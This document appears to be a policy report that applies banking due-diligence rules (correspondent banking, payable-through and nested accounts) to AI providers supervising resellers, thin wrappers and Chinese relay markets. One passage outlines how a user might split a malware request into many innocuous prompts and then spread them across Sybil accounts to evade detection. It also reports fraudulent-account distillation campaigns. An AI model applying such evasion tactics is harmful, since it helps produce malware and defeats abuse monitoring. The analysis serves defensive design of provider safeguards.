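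In 2011, SEC staff recognized that stricter conditions might lead some brokers to stop making reliance agreements. Yet SIFMA reported in 2018 that brokers were still using the relief, and it asked for the same conditions to continue. This suggests that at least some brokers found the protection worth the extra work.

### An AI provider and an unsupervised reseller

In the AI version of this case, firm A is an AI provider and firm B is a reseller that checks its users' passports but has no supervisor. The same man shows B the same forged passport, gets an account and uses A's model to write malware.

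If the financial rules applied, A could not rely on B under any of them. FATF, the EU and the UK require the intermediary to be supervised. The US rule requires it to have a federal regulator and be subject to a program rule, and the SEC's letters waive only the second requirement. A would itself have to check the man or hire B to apply A's procedures, and it would answer for B's mistakes as it would for any contractor's. The US rule would give the same result as the others because the safe harbor would never apply.

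Today's AI contracts assign responsibility the other way. Under terms like Anthropic's, B would generally bear the cost of the man's conduct, even though it has no duty to verify who its users are. That gives B some reason to be careful, but less if it is a small company that could not pay a large claim. A contract also gives no public authority the power to penalize B for poor checks.

A US-style safe harbor would be risky for AI resellers. When a US bank relies on a broker and escapes responsibility, the broker still has a regulator and its own duty to identify the customer. If an AI provider could escape responsibility by collecting a certificate from an unsupervised reseller, there might be no firm answerable to a regulator for a bad check. The adviser letters suggest contract terms that would help, such as access to the reseller's records and prompt warnings about suspicious users. But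 the provider would have to enforce those terms itself, against a reseller whose sales bring it revenue.

The comparison also fits some AI customers better than others. In reliance, the customer normally has a relationship with both firms. A software company that buys Claude through Bedrock fits this pattern because it has contracts with both AWS and Anthropic. Anthropic could use AWS's customer checks much as a bank uses a broker's, although no financial supervisor oversees how AWS makes them. A wrapper's end users have no contract with Anthropic, so their position is closer to the Ugandan importer's with the New York bank.

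## How do banks vet other banks, and what would the same review ask of an AI reseller?

Because the New York bank checks the Ugandan bank and not the importer, it needs to find out how well the Ugandan bank checks its own customers. An AI provider could review a reseller the same way, although with less outside help.

### Recommendation 13

FATF's Recommendation 13 covers cross-border correspondent accounts and similar relationships, such as those that financial firms set up to trade securities for each other's customers. According to the text that CFATF reproduces, countries should require a correspondent bank to carry out normal CDD on the respondent and also to:

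- gather enough information to understand the respondent's business fully, and use public information to judge its reputation and the quality of its supervision;
- assess the respondent's controls against money laundering and terrorist financing;
- get approval from its own senior management before it opens the account;
- understand clearly what each bank is responsible for.

A further measure applies to payable-through accounts, which the respondent's customers can use directly.

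The ban on shell banks applies regardless of how a correspondent assesses the risk. FATF requires the people who actually run a bank to work in the country that licensed it, so a local agent or a few junior staff don't count as a physical presence. The correspondent must also satisfy itself that the respondent doesn't let shell banks use its accounts. Under the Basel Committee's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing* (2026), a correspondent that still has doubts after its inquiries should reject the applicant.

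FATF suggests that the two banks set out each side's responsibilities in a written agreement before the service starts. The agreement could limit the types or volume of payments, state who else may use the account, and set conditions for answering questions about particular payments. It should also explain how the correspondent will judge whether the respondent is checking its customers properly. The Basel Committee also expects a written agreement, but US rules don't require one.

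### How a bank assesses another bank's controls

At a minimum, FATF expects the correspondent to review the respondent's systems and confirm that an independent auditor, internal or external, checks them. For a riskier respondent, the correspondent might read the audit itself, interview compliance officers, commission an outside review or visit. The correspondent can get much of its information from the respondent but has to verify it against sources such as company registers, licensing records, enforcement databases and newspapers.

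A common starting point is the Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire of the Wolfsberg Group (2023), an association of large international banks. The questionnaire has 132 numbered items in 14 sections. A privately owned bank must name everyone who holds 10% or more of it. Other questions ask:

- how many full-time staff work on financial crime;
- whether other firms carry out any of the bank's checks;
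- how the bank handles customers it has previously expelled if they try to return;
- when it last calibrated its monitoring software;
- whether it allows other banks or payment companies to use its services for their own customers;
- how often auditors examine its controls, and whether it follows up their findings.

Two people must sign the questionnaire, normally the head of correspondent banking and the head of financial crime compliance. Each certifies that the answers are "complete and correct to my honest belief". The bank also promises to update the questionnaire at least every 18 months. The Wolfsberg Group's *CBDDQ/FCCQ FAQs V3.0* describes the questionnaire as sufficient in most circumstances, but also as a basis for discussion between the two banks.

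China Construction Bank's Toronto branch has published its completed form, which shows what a correspondent can and can't learn this way. The branch disclosed that it occasionally relies on other banks to verify identities when several banks lend to the same borrower. A correspondent could then ask which banks and how often. Asked about visits to high-risk business customers, the branch replied that it visits "if warranted" and telephones customers on its watchlist every quarter. That answer gives a schedule for the calls but not for the visits, so a correspondent can't tell whether the branch visits customers every month or has never visited one.

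The Wolfsberg Group's *Financial Crime Principles for Correspondent Banking 2022* calls for someone from the correspondent bank to visit the respondent bank before the relationship begins or soon afterwards, unless other measures are enough. FATF suggests considering a visit for riskier respondents, so the banks' own principles are stricter on this point. They also tell correspondents to avoid any respondent that is unlicensed or unregulated, or that has inadequate controls and gives no convincing promise to fix them.

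The correspondent repeats the review periodically, and more often for riskier respondents. Bad publicity or unusual activity can prompt a new review. The Wolfsberg principles suggest comparing what the respondent said about its controls with how they have worked in practice. For example, a bank may have written that it always identifies the payer, but send payment messages with "one of my customers" in the name field. The Basel Committee recommends testing a sample of messages for such gaps, and warns banks not to treat due diligence as a "paper-gathering exercise".

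### The US rules

The US regulation 31 CFR 1010.610 puts these ideas into law. Bank examiners apply it using a manual from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which updated the relevant part in August 2023, according to ABA Banking Journal's *BSA/AML examination manual updated* (2023).

FFIEC's *Due Diligence Programs for Correspondent Accounts for Foreign Financial Institutions* explains that a US bank must have a general due diligence program for all the correspondent accounts it holds for foreign institutions. The bank assesses each account's money laundering risk by considering the foreign institution's business and markets, the account's purpose and expected activity, the length of the relationship, supervision in the institution's home country and what the bank can reasonably learn about the institution's record. It must then review activity periodically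 to see whether the account is being used as expected, though the review doesn't normally cover every payment.

Enhanced due diligence is compulsory for a foreign bank with any of three kinds of license:

- an offshore license, which forbids the bank to deal with the citizens or in the currency of the country that issued it;
- a license from a country that an international body has designated as uncooperative against money laundering, if the United States belongs to that body and agrees;
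- a license from a country that the US Treasury has singled out for special measures over money laundering.

For these banks, the correspondent must take reasonable steps to scrutinize the account more closely, which can include examining the foreign bank's anti-money-laundering program. If the foreign bank's shares aren't publicly traded, the correspondent must identify each owner of 10% or more. It must also find out whether other foreign banks use the account. These rules would cover an ordinary Ugandan bank only if one of the two designations applied to Uganda, but the New York bank could take the same steps anyway.

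A US bank must also have procedures for when it can't complete a review, for example because the foreign bank won't name its owners. These must cover when to refuse the account, suspend transactions, report suspicious activity to the authorities or close the account. The regulation leaves the choice among these to the bank, so an incomplete review doesn't automatically end the relationship.

Examiners check whether the bank follows its own program. Under FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, they select a sample of correspondent accounts and test the bank's work on each. Even when the files are in order, examiners may learn little about whether the foreign bank catches criminals. In April 2026, the Treasury proposed to move anti-money-laundering programs in general toward effectiveness "rather than mere technical compliance" (FinCEN, *Key Changes Program NPRM*,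 2026).

### How an alert becomes a question

Suppose the importer in Kampala, who normally pays the Chicago supplier about $20,000 a month, sends six payments of $45,000 in two weeks to a newly formed trading company. The New York bank's software flags the payments after they have gone through.

Under the Wolfsberg Group's *Transaction Monitoring Request for Information Best Practice Guidance* (2022), an analyst should first look for an explanation in the bank's own files, earlier requests and public sources. If there isn't one, the analyst sends the Ugandan bank a request for information, with a brief reason and a deadline. The request should contain only questions relevant to the investigation, which here might cover the importer's owners, the activity the Ugandan bank expected and the importer's connection with the trading company. The analyst might also ask when the account was opened,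 since a new account can mean that other banks have already dropped the customer.

The Ugandan bank searches its records and, if the answer isn't there, contacts the importer. It usually has 10 to 30 business days to reply. If the payments are much larger than it expected, it should say whether it is comfortable with them and why. It may also begin its own investigation, because the New York bank has noticed something it missed.

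Privacy or bank secrecy laws may prevent the Ugandan bank from answering fully. It should then explain the restriction and, if it can, confirm that it has reviewed the customer and say whether it has concerns. Where the law requires the customer's consent, the guidance recommends obtaining it in advance through the account terms.

If the New York bank doesn't get an adequate answer, it may have to report the payments as suspicious. It can also tell the Ugandan bank that it won't handle any more payments to or from the importer until it gets one. This puts pressure on the Ugandan bank without cutting off its other customers.

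One late reply may only mean that the records were hard to find, but repeated failures suggest that the Ugandan bank doesn't know its customers or can't manage the risks they pose. The Wolfsberg guidance therefore tells correspondents to track the speed and quality of replies, and a poor record can lead them to reassess the whole relationship. FATF also wants correspondents to consider past failures when deciding how closely to monitor an account.

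FATF requires a bank to end a relationship whose risks it can't manage. But the bank should first explore other options, such as restricting some services while the respondent fixes the problem. It should explain its concerns to the respondent's senior management and consider giving notice, so that the respondent has time to find another correspondent.

### The same review for an AI reseller

Suppose a small company sells a coding assistant built on Claude. It has 40,000 users and lets several distributors sell the product under their own names. The table adapts the banks' questions to this company and lists ways Anthropic or a cloud platform could check the answers.

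| Item | Question for the reseller | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Who owns 10% or more, and who runs the company? | Company registers, the owners' IDs and a meeting with the managers |
| Customers served | Who are the users, where are they and how much use is normal? | Billing totals by country, compared with actual traffic |
| Identity checks | What must users prove, and when does the company ask for more? | User files that the provider picks at random; trial sign-ups with defective details |
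| Abuse detection | What does the company look for, and who reviews alerts? | Harmless test prompts that should trigger an alert; a sample of closed cases |
| Logs | What does the company record, and for how long? | Several past requests, chosen by the provider, for the company to trace to users |
| Staff | How many people handle abuse, and can they suspend a paying customer? | Interviews, work schedules and examples of suspensions |
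| Incident record | What serious misuse has occurred, and has any provider suspended the company? | Incident files, court records, news reports and provider notices |
| Sub-resellers | Who else sells access, and who checks their users? | Distributor contracts and a separate code for each distributor's traffic |
| Independent testing | Who last tested the controls, and what did they find? | The full report, sent directly by the tester, and proof of repairs |
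| Response times | How quickly can the company answer a question about a user? | Dated records of past requests and an unannounced trial request |

The provider can test some of these answers more easily than a bank could. A New York bank can hardly send someone to Kampala with a false passport to test the Ugandan bank's checks, but Anthropic could buy a subscription to the coding assistant, enter an obviously invalid company number and see whether it still got access. The contract should authorize such tests in advance, so that the reseller can't treat them as fraud.

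The ban on shell banks needs more adaptation for AI resellers, because many legitimate software companies have no office and a rule requiring premises would exclude them. The provider could instead require at least one identifiable manager with the authority and technical access to suspend users. If the only contact is a sales agent who can't access the logs, the provider should refuse the account.

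Requests for information would also work differently. Suppose Anthropic sees 300 slight variations of a forbidden request under one of the company's user codes. It could ask the company whether the code belongs to one person or a classroom, when the account was opened, what the user had to prove and whether the same payment card appears on other accounts. The company could answer these questions without naming the user, which might ease its fear of losing customers to Anthropic. The company would still need suitable terms with its users, and Anthropic would need a contract that clearly covers questions about those users.

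The banks' timetable of thirty business days, or about six weeks, is too slow for AI resellers. AWS and Google keep prompts for the newest Claude models for no more than 30 days, so the evidence could disappear before the reply arrived. A user could also do a great deal of harm in that time, since software can send thousands of requests in an hour. It would be better to suspend the user's code at once in serious cases, preserve the logs and expect a first answer within a day or two. A correspondent does something similar when it stops one importer's payments but keeps the respondent's account open. Suspending a single user works only if the reseller sends a separate code for each one.

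Few providers could carry out the full review on every wrapper, and most wrappers wouldn't justify it. For a program that summarizes leases for one law firm, the ownership and customer questions might be enough. Providers should ask all ten questions about a thin wrapper that gives anonymous users almost unrestricted access to a powerful model, or about a company with its own distributors. As in Recommendation 13, a senior person outside the sales team should approve the riskier accounts.

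### Self-reported answers and missing supervisors

A questionnaire contains what a company is willing to report about itself. The Wolfsberg declaration does little to change this, because a manager who has never tested the monitoring software can honestly believe it works. An older form, Sbanken's *AML Questionnaire*, states that the firm using it remains responsible for adequate due diligence, which may include independently verifying the answers.

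This weakness matters less between banks because both the respondent and the correspondent have supervisors. The Ugandan bank risks punishment at home if its customer checks are poor, whatever it tells the New York bank. US examiners can review the New York bank's files and ask why it accepted a vague answer.

Most AI resellers have no such supervisor, and no examiner samples a provider's files on its resellers. If Anthropic followed the Wolfsberg principles literally, it would have to avoid most resellers because they are unregulated. It also can't just ask whether a reseller complies with the law on customer checks, because usually no such law applies. It would have to write its own standard and check whether the reseller meets it.

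Independent testing therefore matters more for AI resellers than for banks, but a reseller that chooses and pays its own tester can choose a lenient one. The provider should set the scope, pick the sample and receive the results directly. Even then, the provider may be reluctant to act on a bad report about a reseller that brings in a lot of revenue. Banks have the same conflict of interest, but they must also justify their decisions to an examiner.

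Payment companies that hold accounts at banks and move money for their own customers may be a closer parallel to AI resellers. AMLP Forum, summarizing Wolfsberg guidance on these companies, mentions difficulties created by intermediaries, bundled payments and uneven regulation. Banks serving them need to understand each company's business model and customers, much as an AI provider would need to understand a reseller's. But FATF expects countries to supervise businesses that transfer money, so this precedent assumes more outside oversight than most AI resellers have.

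## When must the provider know its customer's customers?

A correspondent bank normally doesn't have to check the people its respondent serves. The main exception is for accounts those people can use directly. The same distinction is useful for AI, because some wrappers tightly control what their users can do with a model, while others give them nearly full access to it.

### FATF's position on customers' customers

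By the mid-2010s, many banks worried that they had to know their customers' customers. FATF lists this confusion among the causes of de-risking, in which banks end relationships with whole classes of customers instead of managing the risk of each. FATF tried to correct the mistake in a public statement in June 2015, but banks asked for more detail. FATF then wrote in its 2016 guidance that there is "no expectation, intention or requirement" for a correspondent to carry out customer due diligence on its respondent's customers.

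The New York bank therefore doesn't have to check the Ugandan importer, either when it opens the Ugandan bank's account or later. FATF doesn't count a request for information about an unusual payment as CDD. CDD would mean keeping a file on every customer of the Ugandan bank. US rules are similar. FFIEC tells examiners that banks have no general duty to check a foreign bank's customers, although a bank may need to ask about those customers to report suspicious activity or comply with sanctions.

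### Payable-through accounts

Suppose the Ugandan bank gives the importer a chequebook for the bank's own dollar account in New York. The importer can now write the Chicago supplier a cheque for $20,000, which the New York bank pays from that account. Because the importer can draw on the account directly, it is a payable-through account.

According to FFIEC's *Payable Through Accounts*, hundreds or even thousands of a foreign bank's customers may be able to sign for a single payable through account at a US bank. They can write cheques and make deposits in the United States like any other account holder, but may not have gone through the US bank's account-opening checks. Some US banks ask only for a copy of each customer's signature card.

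For these accounts, FATF expects the correspondent to:

- have procedures that let it identify the ultimate user;
- satisfy itself that the respondent has carried out CDD on the customers with direct access and monitors their transactions;
- satisfy itself that the respondent can provide information about an individual customer on request.

FATF's *Recommendation 13* covers only the respondent's customer due diligence and its ability to provide the resulting information. The non-binding 2016 guidance adds the ability to identify the user. Under both, the respondent does the checking.

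US examiners expect more. A US bank should have "substantially the same information" about the users of a payable-through account as about its direct customers, or be able to get it through a trusted third party. The FFIEC also recommends a contract that restricts who may use the account and gives the US bank access to the foreign bank's audits of it. If the US bank doesn't have enough information about the users, it should consider closing the account, even without evidence of a crime.

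The US rules on enhanced due diligence cover foreign banks with certain high-risk licenses. Where appropriate, the US bank must take reasonable steps to learn from the foreign bank who has authority to direct transactions through a payable-through account, where the money comes from and who ultimately owns it. For example, if an importer's bookkeeper can sign cheques on the account and a silent partner owns the money, the US bank should find out about both people.

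There is little evidence of how well these rules work. FinCEN's *Special Due Diligence Programs for Certain Foreign Accounts* (2009) reviewed the US due diligence rules as a whole. FinCEN staff found 7,231 suspicious activity reports from 2008 that used related terms and read 108 of them, but could not link the extra scrutiny that banks described to the rules. Banking regulators also had trouble working out how many institutions the enhanced rules covered, mainly because those rules were so narrow.

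### Why direct access changes the duty

When the importer asks the Ugandan bank to make an ordinary payment, the bank can question, delay or refuse the request, so the New York bank receives only payments that the Ugandan bank has agreed to send. With a chequebook, the importer can spend the money without first asking the Ugandan bank, which may not learn about a cheque until the New York bank has paid it.

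The New York bank has therefore lost a check that normally takes place before each payment reaches it. Knowing more about the user partly makes up for this. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering Programs* (2007) lists payable-through accounts among the arrangements that may carry greater risk and justify a closer look at the respondent's controls.

For AI, the equivalent question is whether the wrapper exercises any real control between the user's request and the model.

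### A test for thin wrappers

Five signs suggest that a wrapper's users have nearly direct access. The table applies them to two imaginary products. An API key is a secret code that lets software send requests under a particular account.

| Sign of thinness | Tax-filing assistant | General chat front end |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form prompts | Users fill in fields and choose from menus | Users type whatever they like |
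| Unchanged outputs | Software checks the answer and puts it in a tax form | Users see the model's answer word for word |
| User-chosen models | The company chooses the model | Users choose from a list |
| No filtering by the wrapper | The product rejects requests unrelated to tax | The product passes on every request |
| Keys handed to users | Only the company's servers hold the key | Some users get a key for their own software |

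The providers' safety advice supports several of these signs. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests restricting users to a limited set of prompts or a particular collection of documents. OpenAI recommends using menus instead of open text where possible, and drawing answers from approved material instead of generating new ones. Both companies give this advice to reduce misuse, not to classify wrappers, but each measure takes some control away from the user.

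A provider can check for most of the signs with an ordinary subscription. For example, it could type a request for computer code into the tax assistant's "other income" field. If the assistant writes the code, it is a thinner layer over the model than its design suggests.

A wrapper that gives its users keys should count as thin for that reason alone, because a user with a key is in much the same position as the importer with a chequebook. The other signs matter more in combination. GitHub Copilot falls somewhere in the middle because it accepts free-form requests and lets users choose the model, but filters both requests and answers. The provider would need to know how well those filters work before deciding how much it should know about the users.

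If the model behind a thin wrapper can do little harm, the provider may not need to know anything about the wrapper's users. FFIEC's standard of "substantially the same information" suggests a way to decide how much information to require. If a provider requires ID from direct customers who want a particular model, a thin wrapper that offers the model should check its users' ID too. Otherwise, people could avoid the provider's check by subscribing to the wrapper. If the provider asks direct customers only for an email address, it has little reason to demand more from the wrapper's users.

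### A wrapper with 50,000 users

Suppose a general chat front end has 50,000 users, who each send ten requests a day. One user wants to write malware but expects the model to refuse, so they split the job into 60 harmless-looking requests and send them over three weeks, mixed in with ordinary ones. During that time, the provider receives 10.5 million requests from the front end. Even if the provider can analyze all of them, how much it can do depends on what the front end sends with each request.

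#### One shared account

If all the requests arrive under one account with nothing to separate the users, the provider can still catch a request that is dangerous by itself. But it would struggle to find the 60 pieces among 10.5 million requests, or to tell whether they came from one person.

The provider can refuse individual requests or suspend the account. Bans are routine, and Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). But suspending this shared account would cut off 49,999 other people. Under OpenAI's procedure for GPT-5, an organization that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets a warning by email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organization loses access to the model. The wrapper could use that time to find the person responsible if it had recorded which user sent each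 request.

Banks have had a similar problem with mixed accounts. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering Programs; Special Due Diligence Programs for Certain Foreign Accounts* (2006) describes criminals laundering money by mixing a customer's funds with a foreign bank's own, so that the customer's transactions looked like the bank's. As a partial remedy, FATF suggests that money transfer companies keep one account for their own business and another for their customers'. A wrapper could likewise use one key for its staff and another for its users, but all 50,000 users would still share one key.

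A shared account intrudes least on privacy because the provider receives no names or user codes. The provider still receives the personal details people put in their prompts, and after an alert it may have to look through many innocent people's requests to find the ones it wants.

#### A stable code for each user

If the wrapper attaches a consistent pseudonymous code to each user's requests, the provider can examine one user's history. The malware author has sent 210 requests in three weeks, and the 60 pieces make up more than a quarter of them. Software is much more likely to detect the pattern among these 210 than among 10.5 million requests.

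The provider can then block only that code. OpenAI can also take the milder step of delaying its answers to a suspicious user while it runs extra checks.

The user could get around this by opening 20 accounts and sending three pieces from each. Ansari lists this tactic, known as a Sybil attack, among the threats from users. OpenAI tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and says that requiring a credit card or an ID reduces the risk of misuse. For people who aren't logged in, it accepts a code for each session instead. That code may last only one visit, so it gives the provider little help with a job spread over three weeks.

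Giving each user a separate code protects privacy less than a shared account does, because the provider can build a detailed profile of one person, whose prompts may reveal who they are. If the wrapper makes the code by hashing the user's email address, anyone with a list of addresses can hash them the same way and look for matches. A random code avoids this problem. Vercel accepts either kind and sends the same code to each provider when it switches a request between them, so two companies could hold parts of one person's history under the same code.

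#### Full identity passed upstream

If the wrapper checks each user's ID and sends the provider the name and date of birth, the provider can recognize the same person across several wrappers and its own direct accounts. It could easily spot twenty accounts in one name and ban them all, though someone with a stolen ID could still get past the check.

The loss of privacy is much greater. The provider would hold people's names alongside their questions about illness, divorce or debt, and a leak or a court order could expose both. If five of the 50,000 users were dangerous, the provider would also have identified 49,995 who were not. The law may also be an obstacle. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics have considered customer identification by cloud providers incompatible with other rules, such as those on privacy. Passing on the identities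 of a wrapper's users would probably raise stronger objections.

#### What the banking rules would require

The payable-through rules don't require the respondent to send every customer's file to the correspondent in advance. The nearest equivalent for the chat front end is a stable code for each user and a wrapper that has verified the user's identity and will disclose it to the provider on request. A code that leads only to an unverified email address wouldn't be enough.

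FATF's *Draft Recommendation 16 Guidance for consultation* allows a similar compromise for domestic payments, which can carry only an account number or a reference number if the full information can follow within three business days. Larger cross-border payments must carry the payer's details from the start. An AI provider might similarly accept codes in place of customers' details from a wrapper whose promises it could easily enforce, and ask for more from one in a country where it could not.

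### Does seeing the prompt make up for not seeing the user?

An AI provider might seem to need to know less about users than a correspondent bank does, because the provider can often see every prompt, while the bank sees only payment data. A request for malware may reveal its purpose, whereas a $45,000 payment looks much the same whether it buys furniture or launders money.

This is a good argument for requests that are dangerous whoever makes them, because the provider can refuse them immediately without knowing who sent them. But the bank sees more than the comparison suggests. Under FATF's revised payment rules, which it expects countries to implement fully by the end of 2030, a cross-border payment above a minimum amount must carry the payer's name, account number, address and date of birth. Intermediary banks must pass this information on unaltered. The New York bank can therefore connect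 several payments by the same importer, while an AI provider may be unable to tell that two prompts came from the same user when users share an account.

Many prompts are also ambiguous without some knowledge of the user. A request to find a weakness in a company's network could come from its own security team or from a thief. OpenAI acknowledges in *Cybersecurity checks* that its safeguards may sometimes flag legitimate security work. It also runs a program that gives approved people and organizations access to its cybersecurity models, so even a company that can read the prompts sometimes wants to know who is asking. Some providers can't read the prompts, as with most Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock.

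A provider's access to prompts weakens the case for resellers giving it their users' names. The more the provider can learn from what people write, the more harm it could do by attaching their names, and a stable code for each user is enough to link that user's requests.

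## What happens when an intermediary hides further intermediaries?

Giving each user a separate code helps only if the wrapper's customers are the people who use the model. Some customers resell their access, and the provider may not know that the next firm in the chain exists. Banks face the same problem when a respondent lets other banks send payments through its correspondent account.

### Nested accounts

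Many small banks have no account with a large international bank. A small bank can instead open an account with a bigger bank in its region and send dollar payments through that bank's account in New York, an arrangement called nesting. The Basel Committee describes nesting as "generally legitimate" because it connects small local banks to the international financial system.

A respondent bank may let other banks use its correspondent account as long as it discloses this. FATF expects the correspondent to know that these nested banks use the account, where they do business and what transactions their customers make. The correspondent should also understand how the respondent controls the risks, including whether the respondent has enough staff to review payments. The respondent's payment messages must name everyone involved in the payment.

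The respondent doesn't have to list every nested bank. The Basel Committee suggests that the correspondent ask how many there are, what kind of institutions they are and whether they operate in the respondent's own country. Location matters because the respondent probably knows more about banks in its own country than about distant ones. The correspondent can also ask to see the respondent's procedures for checking nested banks.

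FATF also expects the correspondent to have ways of detecting nested banks that the respondent hasn't disclosed, and to act when it finds one. A series of payments from a country where the respondent has no branches would be an obvious warning sign. A correspondent that overlooks such signs risks a penalty from its supervisor.

### One payment through three banks

Suppose a timber merchant in Gulu, in northern Uganda, owes $8,000 to a tool maker in Chicago. The merchant uses a small local bank, which has a dollar account with the Ugandan bank in Kampala. The Kampala bank sends the payment through its account in New York.

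| Bank | Its customer | What it knows about the merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Local bank in Gulu | The merchant | Identity, owners, source of money and usual payments |
| Ugandan bank in Kampala | The local bank | The details in the payment message |
| Correspondent in New York | The Kampala bank | The same details, if the Kampala bank passes them on |

Each bank has checked its own customer, but only the bank in Gulu has a file on the merchant. If the New York bank questions the payment, its request has to go through the Kampala bank to the Gulu bank, and the answer has to come back the same way.

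The New York bank learns even less if the Kampala bank hides the arrangement. If the payment message names the local bank as the sender, the New York bank cannot see the merchant. If the message names the Kampala bank, the New York bank cannot see the local bank either, and may mistake the merchant's payment for the Kampala bank's own business.

An AI reseller can cause the same confusion. If a distributor sends all its customers' requests under one user code, Anthropic sees what looks like one very active person.

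### What relays sell, and to whom

Relays, the unauthorized resellers, spread their customers' requests over many accounts, so reviewing any one account may reveal nothing about the business behind it.

Most of the published evidence concerns China, where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. In the newsletter ChinaTalk, the researcher Qian (2026) reported that buyers of access included students, professors, programmers, hobbyists and companies. Some buyers built the access into their own products or resold it. Qian relied partly on informal conversations, which can identify the kinds of buyers but not how much each kind buys.

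Qian found relays charging about one yuan for a dollar's worth of Claude usage, and put the usual discount at 70% to 90%. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, tracked 49 relays and found median discounts of up to 97.8%. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. These are advertised prices, and buyers may not get the model or amount of usage the relay promised.

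Relays can charge so little partly because they misuse free credits, split subscriptions among many customers and sometimes pay with stolen cards. They may also profit from their customers' conversations, which are useful for training other models. In May 2026, Qian could not confirm that relays were systematically selling these conversations.

According to the Korean columnist 안 (2026), in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, Anthropic alleged in September that the Chinese AI company SenseTime had bought relay users' conversations with Claude from a data vendor. The columnist disclosed a business relationship with MiniMax, another company that Anthropic accused.

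### How many layers?

Qian describes three main groups in the market. Suppliers obtain accounts, relays pool them and forward requests, and smaller resellers buy access wholesale and sell it on. Lenhard counts four layers, including the developers who use the model. *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, adds sales agents, who typically keep 20% to 40% of their sales.

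Not all of these businesses handle the request. An account supplier may only provide the login. A request might go from a user to a small reseller, then to a relay and then to Claude. It can also pass through a cloud platform, because relay networks use cloud accounts as well as Anthropic accounts.

Sometimes even the end user doesn't know that Claude is involved. Anthropic alleged that two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly sent some of their customers' questions to Claude and collected the answers as training data. According to 안, one user who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi uploaded footage from hundreds of street cameras in Chengdu, and that footage went to Claude. Anthropic suspected that this user had links to the Chinese military. If this is true, Kimi was an undisclosed wrapper, and its customers could not decide whether an American company should receive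 their data.

### How large is the market?

There is no reliable total, and the published counts measure different things. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reported in October 2026 that six of roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sold access to Claude. That figure came from one occupant, and the building is in a district full of universities and technology companies, so the proportion can't be applied to other places.

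The national estimate of the number of sellers is very loose. According to 안, The Information put it between thousands and tens of thousands. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), which took the story from a South Korean newspaper, gave only "tens of thousands". Neither account explains the basis for the estimate.

Counts of servers are more precise. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026), an article for Help Net Security, gives two counts from Team Cymru, a cybersecurity company. The company's researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and the count later passed 80,000. But one seller may run many servers, so these could belong to far fewer businesses.

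In the traffic Team Cymru measured over eight days in August, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes to 304 relays in one American cluster. Seventeen relays sent about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic's service and received only 1.4 gigabytes back. This imbalance is consistent with large-scale automated querying, but Team Cymru could not read the prompts. Coding assistants might produce a similar pattern, because they often send long files and get short answers.

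Payment data also gives a partial view of this market. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 relays and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose in the days after American companies launched new models, although Chainalysis could not confirm why. Its wallet data misses customers who pay through WeChat or Alipay, so it doesn't show the market's total revenue.

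Anthropic can see activity on its own service that outsiders can't. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and of using the answers for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. One relay network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic did not state how many of this network's accounts were among the 24,000, so the two figures can't be added.

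A later accusation involved far more traffic from fewer accounts. ThePrint reported that Anthropic had attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account per day. The February campaigns averaged about 700 per account over the whole period. The number of accounts is a poor measure of how much a network uses Claude.

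These figures include only activity that Anthropic detected and attributed to particular companies. Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House are wrong to treat the relay economy as something a few AI developers built for distillation. The network that mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests supports this view, since those developers were evidently sharing it with other buyers.

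### What model does the customer get?

A relay's customer cannot check which model answered a question as easily as the timber merchant can ask the tool maker whether the $8,000 arrived.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the CISPA Helmholtz Center, a German cybersecurity institute, searched code published with academic papers and found 17 relays that researchers had used in 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of them. Most of the relays used different software from the kind that dominated Team Cymru's scan, so the scan may have missed part of the market.

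The team tested only three of the relays, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. It bought access to eight models from each, 24 combinations in all, and compared their answers with those from the official services. It also tried to identify each model by fingerprinting, which means comparing its answers to set questions with those of known models. In trials on models the researchers already knew, this method was right 96% of the time.

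Eleven of the 24 combinations failed the fingerprint check. Two relays that sold DeepSeek's reasoning model appeared to supply its ordinary chat model instead. One of the two scored about 39 percentage points lower than the official service on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test.

Another relay sold OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini but appeared to supply Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with published weights. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B separately, it scored 3.3% on the AIME math exam, compared with 14.4% for GPT-4o-mini, but the two models were within two points of each other on a difficult science test. A customer who asks only easy questions might therefore never notice the switch.

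The fingerprints don't always identify the substitute correctly. Two relays selling GPT-5 appeared to supply GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model, yet their AIME scores were only 2 to 8 points lower than the official service's. A model that small should have scored far lower, so a stronger substitute is more likely. A failed check also doesn't always mean the customer received a weaker model, since two relays appeared to supply a newer version of Google's Gemini Flash than the customer had ordered.

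In the audit's most widely quoted result, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on a set of medical exam questions through Google but about 37% through the three relays. The model's fingerprint matched at all three, so the result does not show substitution. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays reduced the model's reasoning to save money. Qian and 안 both cite the drop as evidence of swapped models and describe the audit as covering all 17 relays.

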